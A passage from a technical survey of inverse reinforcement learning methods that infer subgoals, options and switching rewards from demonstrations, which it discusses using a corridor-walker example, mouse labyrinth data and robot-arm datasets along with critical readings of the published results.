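In the corridor, the motion changes at the door from one step right to one step left. With the door and the shelf as subgoals, the progress vector goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Because the entries must change in order, adding this vector to the state creates only $k+1$ versions of each state for $k$ subgoals, instead of $2^k$.

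The walker passes the key without changing her motion, so this method misses it too. The method can also mark boundaries where the goal stays the same. If she had to walk around a table to reach the door, each turn could count as a transition.

The inferred reward is

$$R(s,a,v) = \theta_f^\top f(s,a) + \theta_s^\top v,$$

where $f$ lists features of the state and action, $v$ is the progress vector and the two $\theta$s are weights. In this formula, progress adds a bonus but leaves the feature weights unchanged. It can reward the agent for completing a stage, but it cannot make being near a wall desirable in one stage and undesirable in the next.

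In the main experiment, a simulated car had to park between two others. From five demonstrations, *HIRL* found two intermediate goals, which the researchers interpret as positioning the car and then turning it to the right angle before reversing. After 1,250 practice attempts, a learner using the inferred reward parked successfully 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary IRL and 17 per cent for a policy copied directly from the demonstrations. When the researchers hid the car's speed, *HIRL* reached 86 per cent after 2,000 attempts, while both alternatives stayed below 10 per cent. Without the speed or the progress vector, the learner lacked the information to determine whether the car should be pulling up or reversing.

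Five demonstrations were also enough for a simulated two-link pendulum to learn to swing its arm above the horizontal. *HIRL* reached a 60 per cent success rate 2.5 times as fast as the alternatives, and copying the policy did better only with 25 demonstrations. In a maze with a single possible route, however, the extra segments slowed learning by 60 per cent.

The paper's summary table is less reliable than these individual results. It lists the same learning speed scores for a grid task and the parking task (299.556 for ordinary IRL and 514.113 for *HIRL*), which is probably a copying error.

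All these results measure task success after further practice. They don't show that the boundaries were in the right places, since almost any sensible series of waypoints along a successful route could help a learner.

### Windowed SWIRL

Krishnan and colleagues developed this work into sequential windowed IRL, or windowed SWIRL. The newer method discards any cluster that does not include a transition from every demonstration, and it can work from recorded states without the actions. It also gives each segment its own reward:

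$$R_i(s) = -(s-\mu_i)^\top C_i (s-\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of the next transition region and $C_i$ determines how much a deviation in each direction costs. In the simplest version, deviations cost most in the directions where the demonstrations varied least. This allows different things to matter at different stages, which *HIRL*'s formula did not.

In the parking task with hidden speed, again with five demonstrations, windowed SWIRL reached 95 per cent success after 250,000 time steps. Training with a single reward from maximum-entropy IRL never succeeded.

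The researchers also tried the method on a surgical robot that had to pick up a sheet of gauze and pull it flat. From 15 demonstrations, the method found four segments, which the researchers identified as reaching, grasping, lifting and tensioning. Copying the demonstrations without dividing them produced a policy that reached the gauze but couldn't grasp it, while copying each segment separately produced one that completed the task.

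These four segments look much more like named events than a turn in a grid does. But the researchers named the segments after finding them, and they had chosen to record the load on the robot's wrist and the flatness of the gauze. The method also assumes that every demonstration succeeds and visits the same regions in the same order. If half the demonstrators checked the door before taking the key and half checked it afterward, no single sequence would fit them all.

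### Later methods

In *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*, Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues (2020) built options from segments of demonstrations, which they found with nonparametric clustering. They inferred a reward for each segment with IRL and generated new paths from those rewards. They then used a classifier that draws a boundary around examples of one kind to learn where each option could start and where it should end. In a grid of four rooms, options learned from human demonstrations improved later learning and planning. This experiment again measures the options' usefulness. Mistakes in the initial segmentation can affect every later stage, a problem Šošić and colleagues had already criticized in earlier segment-first methods.

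*HIRL* detects changes in motion in a demonstration, while the subgoal samplers infer what the agent is heading for. Both ideas appear in more recent robotics work. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) combines clustering of the recorded states with IRL-based recognition of intentions. Each skill in its model has a pattern of movement, a subgoal and a region of feature values that constrains the movement. A user can later refine one skill by demonstrating it again, and the system does not have to segment the new data.

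Other successors have changed the definition of a goal or the unit being grouped. Switching-reward models, such as Sheng and colleagues', drop the single-state reward, and other models infer options and rewards together. In psychology, *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) uses the Chinese restaurant process to group whole sequences of subgoals instead of individual moves.

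In *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?*, Maske, Kieson and colleagues (2016) tested inferred subgoals by using them to teach people. Experts demonstrated how to load a truck with a scale-model excavator, and the researchers divided the recordings wherever a joint started, stopped or reversed its rotation. This produced 14 distinct combinations of joint movements. To find subgoals, they replaced Gibbs sampling with a faster clustering method that starts a new cluster when a point is too far from every existing one.

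In an experiment with 113 participants, instructions based on the inferred subgoals significantly improved novices' speed, safety and retention of the skill. This is evidence that the subgoals can be useful to people as well as to learning algorithms. The result is weaker evidence about what the experts were thinking, because an instruction like "rotate the arm to here" can help a novice even if no expert would have described the task that way.

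## Inferring options together with rewards

Subgoal methods assume that an agent takes a good route to her current goal, apart from random errors. Methods based on options also allow for the agent following familiar routines, so they don't infer a preference from what is only a habit.

### Choosing among routines

In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan apply the Boltzmann rule to a person's choice among options, which include every primitive action. In that rule, $Q(s,o)$ is the long-run reward the person can expect in state $s$ if she follows option $o$ until it ends and then keeps choosing in the same noisy way.

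The analyst sees only her actions. One step to the right could be a choice in itself or the middle of a longer routine, so the likelihood adds up every sequence of options $O$ that could have produced the demonstration $D$:

$$P(D|R) = \sum_O P(D|O)\,P(O|R).$$

$P(O|R)$ is the product of the choice probabilities along the sequence, and $P(D|O)$ is the probability that those options would produce exactly the recorded actions. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over rewards.

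Cundy and Filan's algorithm lists all the option sequences, whose number can grow exponentially. When the options are known, this isn't necessary, because each choice depends only on the state where the last option ended. The analyst can instead work through the record from left to right and keep one running total for each step. The problem is harder when the person's options are unknown, because the number of possible sets of options is enormous.

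### A habit that looks like a preference

Suppose the corridor walker wants only the key at cell 4. She leaves by the door every evening, so out of habit she walks to cell 6 and then doubles back, taking eight moves instead of four.

In a model without options, the two moves past the key must be mistakes if the reward is "key only". The walk's likelihood is then $0.9^6 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.005$. Under "door, then key" it is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, which is 81 times as high. After five such walks, the odds in favour of "door, then key", the wrong reward, are about 3.5 billion to one.

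Now suppose the model includes a routine that always takes her to the door. To keep the sum short, assume that she begins half of her walks with this routine, whatever her reward, and otherwise chooses every step separately. The two likelihoods become

$$\text{key only: } 0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.005 \approx 0.41,$$
$$\text{door, then key: } 0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.43 \approx 0.62.$$

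One walk now favours the wrong reward by only 1.5 to one, and five walks by about eight to one. Some evidence should remain, because somebody who uses the routine half the time would probably have gone straight to the key at least once in five walks.

Cundy and Filan found a similar pattern with a simulated taxi driver on a five-by-five grid. The driver lost one point for every move, except that it could enter up to five cells without penalty, and the analyst had to infer which ones. The paper counts 6.7 million possible rewards, but that includes the same cells in different orders, and there are only about 68,000 distinct sets. The driver had routines for reaching places near the pickup points, so some trips overshot and came back. When the analyst knew these routines, the method continued to assign high probability to the true reward as more trips were added, while standard Bayesian IRL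 assigned it less and less.

In a harder version, the analyst knew only that the driver had at most three routines, each leading to one of 16 cells. After five trips, the hierarchical method gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard method. The simulated driver followed the same model that the analyst used, so this result is a best case.

They also tested the model on people playing Wikispeedia, a game where players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. The model's options led to the articles players visited most often, such as "United States" and "Europe", and it fitted best with about 150 options. Given the start of a path, the model was used to distinguish the player's target from a random article equally far from the current page. Accuracy averaged 66 per cent with options and 62 per cent without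 them, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An earlier method with hand-designed features was more accurate.

The gain is small, but it comes from real rather than simulated players. It concerns only their final targets. The data record clicks but not plans, so a player who passed through "Europe" may or may not have been aiming for it.

### Rewards for options supplied in advance

*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Lee and Hwang, 2019) starts with known options and demonstrations that have an option label at every step, so it does not need to infer the options. It looks for rewards under which no small change to an option's policy or termination rule would increase the total reward.

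In one simulation, a car with a weak engine had to build up speed in a valley before it could climb a hill. The researchers wrote one option for each stage. When the demonstrations had no noise, a learner using the recovered reward found the best policy after one round of training. When the demonstrations contained random actions, the reward remained useful, but a policy copied directly from those demonstrations got worse. This is good evidence about inferring rewards from segments that are already correct, but not about finding the boundary between the two stages.

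### Learning to tell expert from learner

Bayesian IRL usually solves the MDP again for every candidate reward, which is impractical for a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings. Adversarial methods instead train two neural networks against each other, the learner's policy and a discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a move came from the demonstrator, called the expert in this literature, and not from the learner. The learner gets more reward for moves with a higher $D(s,a)$, and training continues until the discriminator can't distinguish the learner's moves from the expert's.

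In the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the discriminator ends up assigning 0.5 to every move. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no usable reward. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) addresses this by putting the learner's own policy into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp\{f(s,a)\}}{\exp\{f(s,a)\} + \pi(a|s)}.$$

The learner's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a|s)$. The learner is therefore rewarded for $f$ and for some randomness in its actions, like a maximum-entropy agent, and $f$ can still be used as a reward after training.

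However, when $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, $f$ equals $\log \pi$. Setting $v$ to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives the same reward, which explains the walker's behaviour but doesn't reveal where she wanted to go. AIRL can go further by splitting $f$ into a reward for the current state and a term for long-run value. *oIRL* (2020) notes that this requires a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same result.

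Researchers have extended both methods to options. *OptionGAN* (2017) follows GAIL and learns a reward and a policy for each option. Jing, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning* that OptionGAN chooses options based only on the current state. It would therefore have the same difficulty with the corridor walk as a single fixed policy.

*oIRL* follows AIRL, with a separate discriminator for each option. In its analysis, *oIRL* claims that every option's reward equals the true reward plus a constant. If so, the options have essentially the same reward, so a boundary between them marks a change of policy but cannot mark a change of goal.

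The researchers trained a policy in one environment and ran it unchanged in another. When they moved the gap in a wall of lava, a policy with four options scored 0.81 out of about 1, and AIRL scored 0.64. For a simulated ant with one shortened leg, a policy with four options scored 167 and AIRL 134, but a policy with two options scored only 123. These results show how well the policies transfer, but they don't show whether the recovered rewards would, and reward transfer is the main argument for inferring rewards.

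### Making the option part of the state

Jing and colleagues show that matching the expert's states and actions does not determine a hierarchical policy, because different options can produce the same actions. Their method, Option-GAIL, has the discriminator compare the current and previous options as well. They prove that only one hierarchical policy can produce a given long-run joint distribution of states, actions, current options and previous options.

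The expert's options are hidden, so Option-GAIL alternates between two steps:

1. It uses the learner's current policy to find the most probable sequence of options for each demonstration. The Viterbi algorithm does this efficiently by keeping only the best sequence that ends in each option at each time.
2. It treats those options as the expert's and trains the discriminator and the learner's policy.

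The uniqueness proof assumes the expert's options are known, but the algorithm has to estimate them, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Option-GAIL also shares GAIL's limitation of recovering only a policy.

Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, apply the same idea to AIRL. Their method, H-AIRL, defines an extended state $(s_t, z_t)$, which combines the current state with the last option, and an extended action $(z_{t+1}, a_t)$, which combines the next option with a primitive action. The policy then has two levels:

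$$\pi(z_{t+1}, a_t \mid s_t, z_t) = \pi_{\text{high}}(z_{t+1} \mid s_t, z_t)\;\pi_{\text{low}}(a_t \mid s_t, z_{t+1}).$$

This lets one policy handle both directions of the corridor walk, as it could if the state recorded whether the door had been visited. The discriminator has the AIRL form, and its function $f(s_t, z_t, z_{t+1}, a_t)$ serves as the recovered reward, which Option-GAIL does not provide. After ideal training, however, $f$ is again just the logarithm of the policy's probability, which now covers the choice of option as well as the action.

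So far, nothing prevents the learner from using one option for everything. H-AIRL discourages this by also maximising directed information, which measures how much the record up to now reveals about the current option:

$$I(X \to Z) = \sum_t \big[ H(Z_t \mid Z_{1:t-1}) - H(Z_t \mid X_{0:t}, Z_{1:t-1}) \big].$$

$X$ is the sequence of states and actions, $Z$ is the sequence of options, and $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty. Each term is the uncertainty about the current option given the earlier options, minus the uncertainty that remains once the states and actions so far are also known. The terms leave out future steps because a robot doesn't have access to them when it chooses an option. In practice, H-AIRL maximises a lower bound on this quantity using a neural network that estimates the options from the history. The same network fills in the expert's hidden options.

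Directed information keeps the options in use, but it doesn't determine where one option should end and the next begin. For example, the walker's outward journey could be split into two options at cell 2, 3 or 4, and in every case her position would be enough to identify the current option.

Chen and colleagues tested H-AIRL on simulated robots, with three training runs per task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, H-AIRL's average return was 3,502, compared with 1,841 without directed information and 2,574 with GAIL in place of AIRL. On a task where an ant-like robot pushes a box aside to enter a room, H-AIRL scored 114, compared with 82 without directed information and 80 with GAIL. The expert scored 116. Directed information and AIRL both improved performance on these tasks.

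### Several tasks at once

*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) extends H-AIRL to demonstrations of several tasks without task or option labels. The method, MH-AIRL, adds a task code that stays the same throughout a demonstration, while the option can change at every step. A second information term encourages behaviour from which the task code can be inferred.

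One test used human demonstrations in a simulated kitchen. Each task required four of seven possible steps, such as moving the kettle or opening the microwave, in a particular order. MH-AIRL scored 353, against the expert's 400. Option-GAIL scored 205 and H-AIRL 84, although H-AIRL had beaten Option-GAIL on all three locomotion tasks in the same study.

In a simpler environment, where the demonstrator reached each goal by moving only horizontally or vertically, MH-AIRL learned four options, one for each direction of movement. These are sensible, reusable skills, and they sped up learning in new mazes. But someone describing a journey would probably say "she went to the goal", which in most cases covers two of these options.

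### High return and correct segments

Most of this evidence consists of returns. A return is a sum of rewards for states and actions, not options, so two hierarchical policies that behave identically earn the same return even if they divide the behaviour differently. A high return therefore shows that the learner can do the task, but not that its segments match the expert's.

Jing and colleagues provide a useful comparison. GAIL-HRL, one of their baselines, has a hierarchical policy but a discriminator that sees only states and actions. The average returns were:

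| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant pushing a box | Arm closing a microwave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 3,656 | 5,006 | 117 | 150 |
| Direct copying | 276 | 589 | 5 | 26 |
| Direct copying with options | 971 | 3,094 | 89 | 90 |
| GAIL | 535 | 2,788 | 55 | 39 |
| GAIL-HRL | 3,697 | 3,688 | 21 | 57 |
| Option-GAIL | 3,700 | 4,837 | 95 | 101 |

GAIL-HRL and Option-GAIL earn nearly the same return on Hopper. In a plot of their options, GAIL-HRL sometimes switches at different points from the expert, while Option-GAIL's switches match the expert's. The plot is labeled Hopper in its caption but Walker in the accompanying text. If the caption is right, the two methods divided the task differently despite their similar returns.

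Even Option-GAIL's agreement with the expert is weak evidence that its segments are correct. The learner's own policy inferred the expert's options shown in the plot, so the comparison shows that the method is consistent with itself. The learner also always used three options on Hopper when the researchers allowed between three and six. But the Hopper and Walker experts were trained with PPO, a standard method that doesn't use options, so there were no true options for any method to recover.

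Returns are also hard to compare between studies. Chen and colleagues report that even the reduced versions of H-AIRL outperformed Option-GAIL, so Option-GAIL must have scored below 1,841 on Hopper in their experiments, about half its score in the table. The two groups used different demonstrations. They also measured returns differently: Jing and colleagues recorded the best average reached during training, while Chen and colleagues waited for performance to settle.

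A more direct test would use an expert whose options are known. Jing and colleagues' ant expert was trained with a hierarchical method, so it had an option at every step. Researchers could hide those options from the learner, then compare them with the ones it infers.

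## Switching rewards in animal and robot behaviour

Researchers can check the segments inferred for a simulated robot against the controller that drove it. They have no such record of a mouse's goals, and rarely have one for a person operating a robot arm. Studies of real behaviour therefore rely on less direct evidence, mainly how well a model predicts actions in new demonstrations and whether its segments make sense to someone who knows the task.

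Several of these studies use the same recordings. Rosenberg and colleagues let ten thirsty mice roam a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth branches like a tree and has 127 nodes, each treated as a state. A water port at one end node gives a drink at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that has just drunk has a reason to leave. Ten other mice, whose water was not restricted, also explored the labyrinth.

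### Four models of a changing reward

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow introduced dynamic IRL in 2022, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*. It blends a small number of goal maps, each of which attaches a reward to every location:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k w_{k,t}\,u_k(s), \qquad w_{k,t} = w_{k,t-1} + \varepsilon_{k,t}.$$

Here $u_k$ is a goal map, $w_{k,t}$ is its weight at step $t$, and $\varepsilon_{k,t}$ is a small random change, so the weights drift. In the corridor, the door's weight could fall while the shelf's rises, and for a while both places would attract the walker. Drifting weights suit motives that build up slowly, such as fatigue, but they produce no boundaries unless the analyst adds a rule for placing them.

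Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume instead that the animal has one of $K$ intentions at each step and switches between them. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), models the switches with a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each intention to any other at the next step. If a mouse keeps its intention with probability 0.9 at every step, its segments last ten steps on average. The switching probabilities depend only on the current intention, so in this model a mouse that has been seeking water for 200 steps is no more likely to give up than one that has just started. They also don't depend on location, so HIQL could not learn that the corridor walker tends to change her goal at the door.

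Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let the probability of switching depend on the animal's location. Their method, switching SWIRL, is unrelated to windowed SWIRL despite the shared name. It also lets the reward depend on the last few states, which matters at the water port, where arriving is worth more than staying. Tracking these past states takes a lot of computation, because even two states at a time make $127^2 = 16{,}129$ combinations in the labyrinth.

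Ke and colleagues tested their method with and without each of its two additions in a simulated grid where an agent alternated between home and water. The method needed both additions to recover the rewards accurately, but only location-dependent switching to recover the segments reliably.

Sheng and colleagues' model, PRISM, replaces the chain and the window with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the demonstration so far. The summary could in principle track something that isn't evident from the current position, such as growing frustration.

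| Model | How the reward changes | What can influence the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | Weights on goal maps drift | The previous weights and random variation |
| HIQL | Jumps between $K$ rewards | The current intention |
| Switching SWIRL | Jumps between $K$ rewards | The current intention and location |
| PRISM | Each step has a probability of belonging to each of $K$ rewards | Everything in the record so far |

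### Gradual or sudden change

HIQL predicted the mice's actions better than dynamic IRL did, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that animals' goals change in steps. But HIQL also did better in their simulations when both methods had a single fixed reward, so part of its lead comes from the way it solves for rewards. A more informative comparison is how much each method gained from extra intentions. In the labyrinth, they improved HIQL's predictions for the thirsty mice considerably and dynamic IRL's only slightly.

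Ke and colleagues note that dynamic IRL is also limited in practice because it needs demonstrations that are already very similar or that the analyst has sorted into similar groups. Earlier analyses of the labyrinth used selected stretches of only about 20 steps.

More recent work allows both kinds of change. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, found that mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives during a trial. They used the same framework to infer how rewards changed as mice learned a labyrinth with cues. The fitted models also generated long stretches of behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance, which is a demanding test because small errors can accumulate when a model continues from its own actions.

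*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes behaviour with reusable patterns whose weights vary over time, then calculates a changing reward from those weights. The calculation is tractable only for discrete states, so the researchers checked the rewards in experiments with discrete states and not in free movement.

### How PRISM assigns steps to intentions

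At step $i$, PRISM's network receives an observation $\varphi_i$ and outputs a weight $f_{i,k}$ for each intention $k$. The weights add up to 1. The method multiplies each weight by $p_{i,k}$, the probability of the recorded action under that intention's reward, then rescales the results. The posterior probability that $z_i$, the intention at step $i$, is $k$ is therefore

$$P(z_i = k \mid \text{record}) = \frac{f_{i,k}\,p_{i,k}}{f_{i,1}\,p_{i,1} + \dots + f_{i,K}\,p_{i,K}}.$$

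Suppose the corridor walker steps back from cell 3 on her way to the door. If the network gives the door a weight of 0.95 and the shelf 0.05, the door's posterior probability is $0.095/(0.095+0.045) \approx 0.68$, and the step looks like a mistake. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the shelf becomes the more probable goal, at 0.69. The more confident the network is in the current goal, the less easily a stumble becomes a new segment.

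Fitting the model means alternating between the assignments and the things they depend on:

1. The algorithm starts with an untrained network and $K$ initial rewards.
2. It calculates the posterior above for every step of every demonstration.
3. It trains the network to bring its weights closer to those posteriors. Optional penalties discourage the weights from changing abruptly between steps.
4. It estimates each reward again, counting every step in proportion to its posterior probability of belonging to that intention.
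5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a stopping rule is met, which took about 140 rounds and five minutes for the labyrinth.

Given the network's output, the posterior at each time step is calculated separately, so the computation in step 2 grows in proportion to $K$. The equivalent computation in HIQL grows with $K^2$ because it covers every possible transition from one intention to another. This extra computation lets HIQL use later moves to revise its estimates of the intentions behind earlier ones. For example, when the walker passes the shelf without stopping, this is evidence that she was not heading there on her first two moves. PRISM cannot make such revisions because its recurrent network uses only the record up to the current time step.

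Sheng and colleagues tested the network's memory with a simulated agent that gave up on its destination after running into barriers. Each barrier raised the probability of giving up by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90 per cent, and the model was not given the count. PRISM predicted the actions best, and in an example trajectory its posterior shifted sharply after the agent repeatedly ran into barriers.

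The results for rewards are less clear. According to the paper's text, PRISM had the lowest error under both of the agent's goals, where the error measures how far the recovered behaviour falls short in value. The paper's table supports this for the goal of giving up (5.60, compared with 6.12 for HIQL), but for reaching the destination, a method with one fixed reward had a lower error (2.06) than PRISM (2.40).

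### Three intentions in the labyrinth

Ke and colleagues divided the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, and Sheng and colleagues used the same division. With three intentions, both methods recovered a reward for reaching the water port (called "water"), one for returning to the entrance ("home") and a more diffuse one for exploring ("explore").

With the history window, rewards in the explore mode of switching SWIRL also depended on where the mouse had just been. On a scale from 0 to 1, reaching the port from elsewhere was worth 0.7. Once the mouse was there, leaving was worth 1.0 and staying only 0.4. The port's 90-second delay would explain this, although the model was not given the delay or the port's location.

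In the published example, port visits come near the end of water segments, and entrance visits usually come at the end of home segments. Simpler versions of switching SWIRL produced many rapid switches and some water segments with no port visit. This is reasonable support for the full version, but Ke and colleagues use a flexible standard for home segments. They also accept those that stop at one of the next two nodes, since the mouse may have ended its journey there.

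PRISM's segments should be interpreted with similar caution. In the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues used both penalties on abrupt changes, so they partly imposed the smoothness of the segments. They also chose three intentions partly to allow a comparison with switching SWIRL, so the matching number of intentions is not an independent finding. The similar reward maps are still informative.

Zhu and colleagues had settled on two intentions for the same group of mice, using the Bayesian information criterion, which scores the fit and subtracts a penalty for each extra parameter. They named the intention that led directly to the water "thirsty" and the one that led back to the entrance "tired". The shorter trajectories they used may have left less exploration to explain. Neither number is necessarily wrong, and Zhu and colleagues consider it an advantage that researchers can choose how finely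 to divide intentions.

### The predictive score and the current action

Held-out log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to actions in demonstrations it was not fitted to, so values closer to zero are better. In the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues report $-0.65$ for PRISM, $-0.73$ for switching SWIRL and $-0.87$ for a model with one fixed reward. If these are natural logarithms averaged over actions, as their size suggests, the models typically gave the recorded action a probability of about 52, 48 and 42 per cent, respectively. Choosing at random among four actions would give 25 per cent.

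PRISM's score may not be a fair test of prediction, because in the tabular experiments the observation $\varphi_i$ contains both the current state and the current action. The network therefore receives the action before it sets the weights that help to predict it. This is harmless if the aim is to explain a finished recording, although the action then counts twice in the posterior, once through the network and once through the policy.

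A walker in the middle of the corridor tosses a coin at every step to choose between left and right. Without her next step in its input, a model can't predict it with a probability above 0.5 on average, which gives a score of $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. But a model could have two intentions, one that steps right with probability 0.9 and one that steps left with probability 0.9. If the network that weights these intentions has the step being predicted in its input, it can put all its weight on the matching intention and score $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.11$. The model then appears to predict the coin tosses well, although its "intentions" are only names for left and right.

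This may have inflated the published score, but the researchers don't give the formula they used to calculate it. If they averaged the policies using the network's weights from the same step, which is the natural reading of the model, the predictions drew on the very actions they were meant to predict. Ke and colleagues' formula for switching SWIRL works forward through the record and calculates the probabilities of the intentions at each step from earlier steps only. The two scores may therefore measure different things, so the gap of 0.08 doesn't establish that PRISM predicts mouse behaviour better.

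Access to the current action does not guarantee a high score either. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a transformer given the same kind of input, the labyrinth score with three intentions was $-0.87$, no better than with a single reward. The penalties on abrupt changes should also limit the advantage of seeing the action, because matching every action would often require rapid switching. Repeating the test with the previous action in place of the current one would settle the matter.

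### Human-operated robot arms

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large collection of demonstrations in which people controlled a robot arm remotely. The method needs discrete states and actions, so they passed each video frame through an existing image-recognition network, then sorted the results into 2,048 states and the arm's continuous movements into 32 action types. A typical demonstration passed through only about eight states, which leaves a coarse record of what the arm was doing.

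With four intentions, the model divided the demonstrations into phases that the researchers named "approach/depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". They describe the boundaries as sharp and consistent across objects and settings. The phases are easy to recognise, and three of them resemble steps a person might mention when explaining the task.

Some of the divisions still differ from how people would ordinarily describe the task. People would normally distinguish moving towards a cup from moving away after putting it down, but the model puts both in one class. They would also seldom mention the small adjustments in the idle phase. The same intention can occur at two points in a task, so its label alone cannot identify a named event.

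The BridgeData results also don't show how much the inferred rewards contribute. The researchers compared image encoders, neural networks and numbers of intentions, but did not report results from a simpler method, such as grouping the arm's movements and the state of its gripper. Closing a gripper is distinctive enough that a method that doesn't infer goals might detect it too.

### Better fit with more intentions

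Since extra intentions never worsen the fit to the demonstrations a model was fitted to, held-out demonstrations could be a better guide to how many there are. A model that has merely memorised noise should predict them badly. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, however, the held-out score kept improving with every added intention:

| Number of intentions | Mouse labyrinth | BridgeData V2 |
|---|---|---|
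| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The researchers describe a plateau in the labyrinth from four intentions onwards, although smaller gains continue beyond that point. BridgeData V2 shows no sign of a plateau. With five or more intentions, the segments became too brief to interpret, and the new classes picked up momentary gripper adjustments. The researchers therefore reported four intentions, the largest number that still produced phases they could name.

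This choice is sensible for a readable summary, but it weakens the claim that the model discovered nameable phases without supervision, because human judgement about what deserves a name helped decide the number of phases. The small movements in the fifth and sixth classes could be just as real as carrying an object, and a robotics engineer might care about them more.

The score may also rise because additional intentions give the network more ways to match the current action, if it receives that action as input. The BridgeData tests used no penalties on abrupt changes, so nothing in the training objective directly discouraged this. It is not entirely clear from the published description whether the network also received action labels in those tests, though the appendix describes the same input for the general case.

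SWIRL also leaves researchers to choose the number of intentions. In their main text, Ke and colleagues describe three intentions as the best fit for the labyrinth, but they report in the appendix that the score levelled off only beyond four. The fourth intention divided exploration into two similar modes, so they kept three for simplicity. For another dataset they chose five because the score levelled off there, but five was also the largest number they plotted.

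Lengthening the history window to three or four states improved the labyrinth score, but the segments stayed close to those from a two-state window.

### Checks other than the researchers' names

None of these labyrinth or robot studies used independent labels of what the mouse or the operator was pursuing at each moment. Researchers who knew the tasks named the goals after examining the inferred rewards and segments. Observed visits to the water port are a useful check on when a mouse arrived, but they don't show when it decided to go, so the evidence for the start of a water segment is weaker than the evidence for its end.

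Comparing the two groups of mice provides a better check on the inferred goals. When Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL to each group separately, it inferred a direct route to the water only for the thirsty mice. The others lingered in the labyrinth or returned to the entrance. *Integrating inverse reinforcement learning into data-driven mechanistic computational models* notes that dynamic IRL also found different time-varying rewards for the two groups. The experimenters controlled access to water, so the difference between the groups doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a reward map. The comparison supports a water-seeking goal in the thirsty group, but it can't verify where the goal changes in any particular trajectory.

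Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water at a time. They called the three inferred intentions "exploitation", "disengaged" and "exploration", and the mice chose correctly 86, 64 and 56 per cent of the time, respectively. These differences fit the names but are not separate evidence for them, because the model's states already included the outcomes of the last three choices.

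Brain recordings came closer to an independent test. Ke and colleagues analysed 159 trajectories of mice wandering an empty arena. Software had divided the movement into types such as walking, grooming and sniffing. The researchers fitted the model without using the experiment's measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Dopamine fluctuations correlated with the inferred rewards at 0.48 and 0.40 for two of the five intentions, and at 0.27, 0.18 and 0.04 for the others.

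These correlations are moderate at best, and they concern the rewards more than the timing of switches. Such evidence can still count against a model, because the researchers could not choose the measurements to suit their segments. A stronger test would be to predict when the dopamine signal changes and compare those times with the inferred boundaries.

### Clustering behaviour before inferring rewards

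HIQL, switching SWIRL and PRISM divide behaviour and infer rewards in the same fit, so a mistake in either task can distort the other. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) propose CoMI-IRL, which separates the tasks. It trains a neural network to represent each whole demonstration as a point, with similar movements close together, then groups the points and infers one reward for each group. The analyst doesn't have to specify the number of groups, but the result depends on how the method measures similarity.

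The researchers tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots whose controllers they had trained to behave in known ways. For three of the robots, it recovered the intended groups exactly. For Reacher, a two-jointed arm that moves its fingertip to a target, the researchers had defined six modes of behaviour, but CoMI-IRL found twelve groups because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent in either direction.

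The twelve groups reflect real differences in how the arm moved, but its true reward depended only on where its fingertip ended up. Grouping by behaviour had therefore split single goals according to how the arm achieved them. On a scale where 0 means that two rewards are equivalent, the separate rewards from CoMI-IRL's best version were on average 0.71 from the true one. A competing method, given the correct number of modes, averaged 0.62. When the researchers combined the rewards for the two elbow positions, CoMI-IRL's distance fell to 0.54.

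CoMI-IRL also gives each demonstration only one label, so it would put the entire corridor walk in a single group. It could separate the outward and return journeys only if another method first split the recording where the walker turns at the door. Long recordings of mice or robot arms would need the same segmentation, and errors in the segment boundaries would carry over into the groups and their rewards.

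## How people divide actions and stories into events

In the labyrinth and robot studies, researchers named the segments after seeing them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have instead asked people who know nothing about any model to mark where one event ends and the next begins. These experiments are the best evidence on what people treat as an event, although participants usually mark events without naming them.

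### Marking and scoring boundaries

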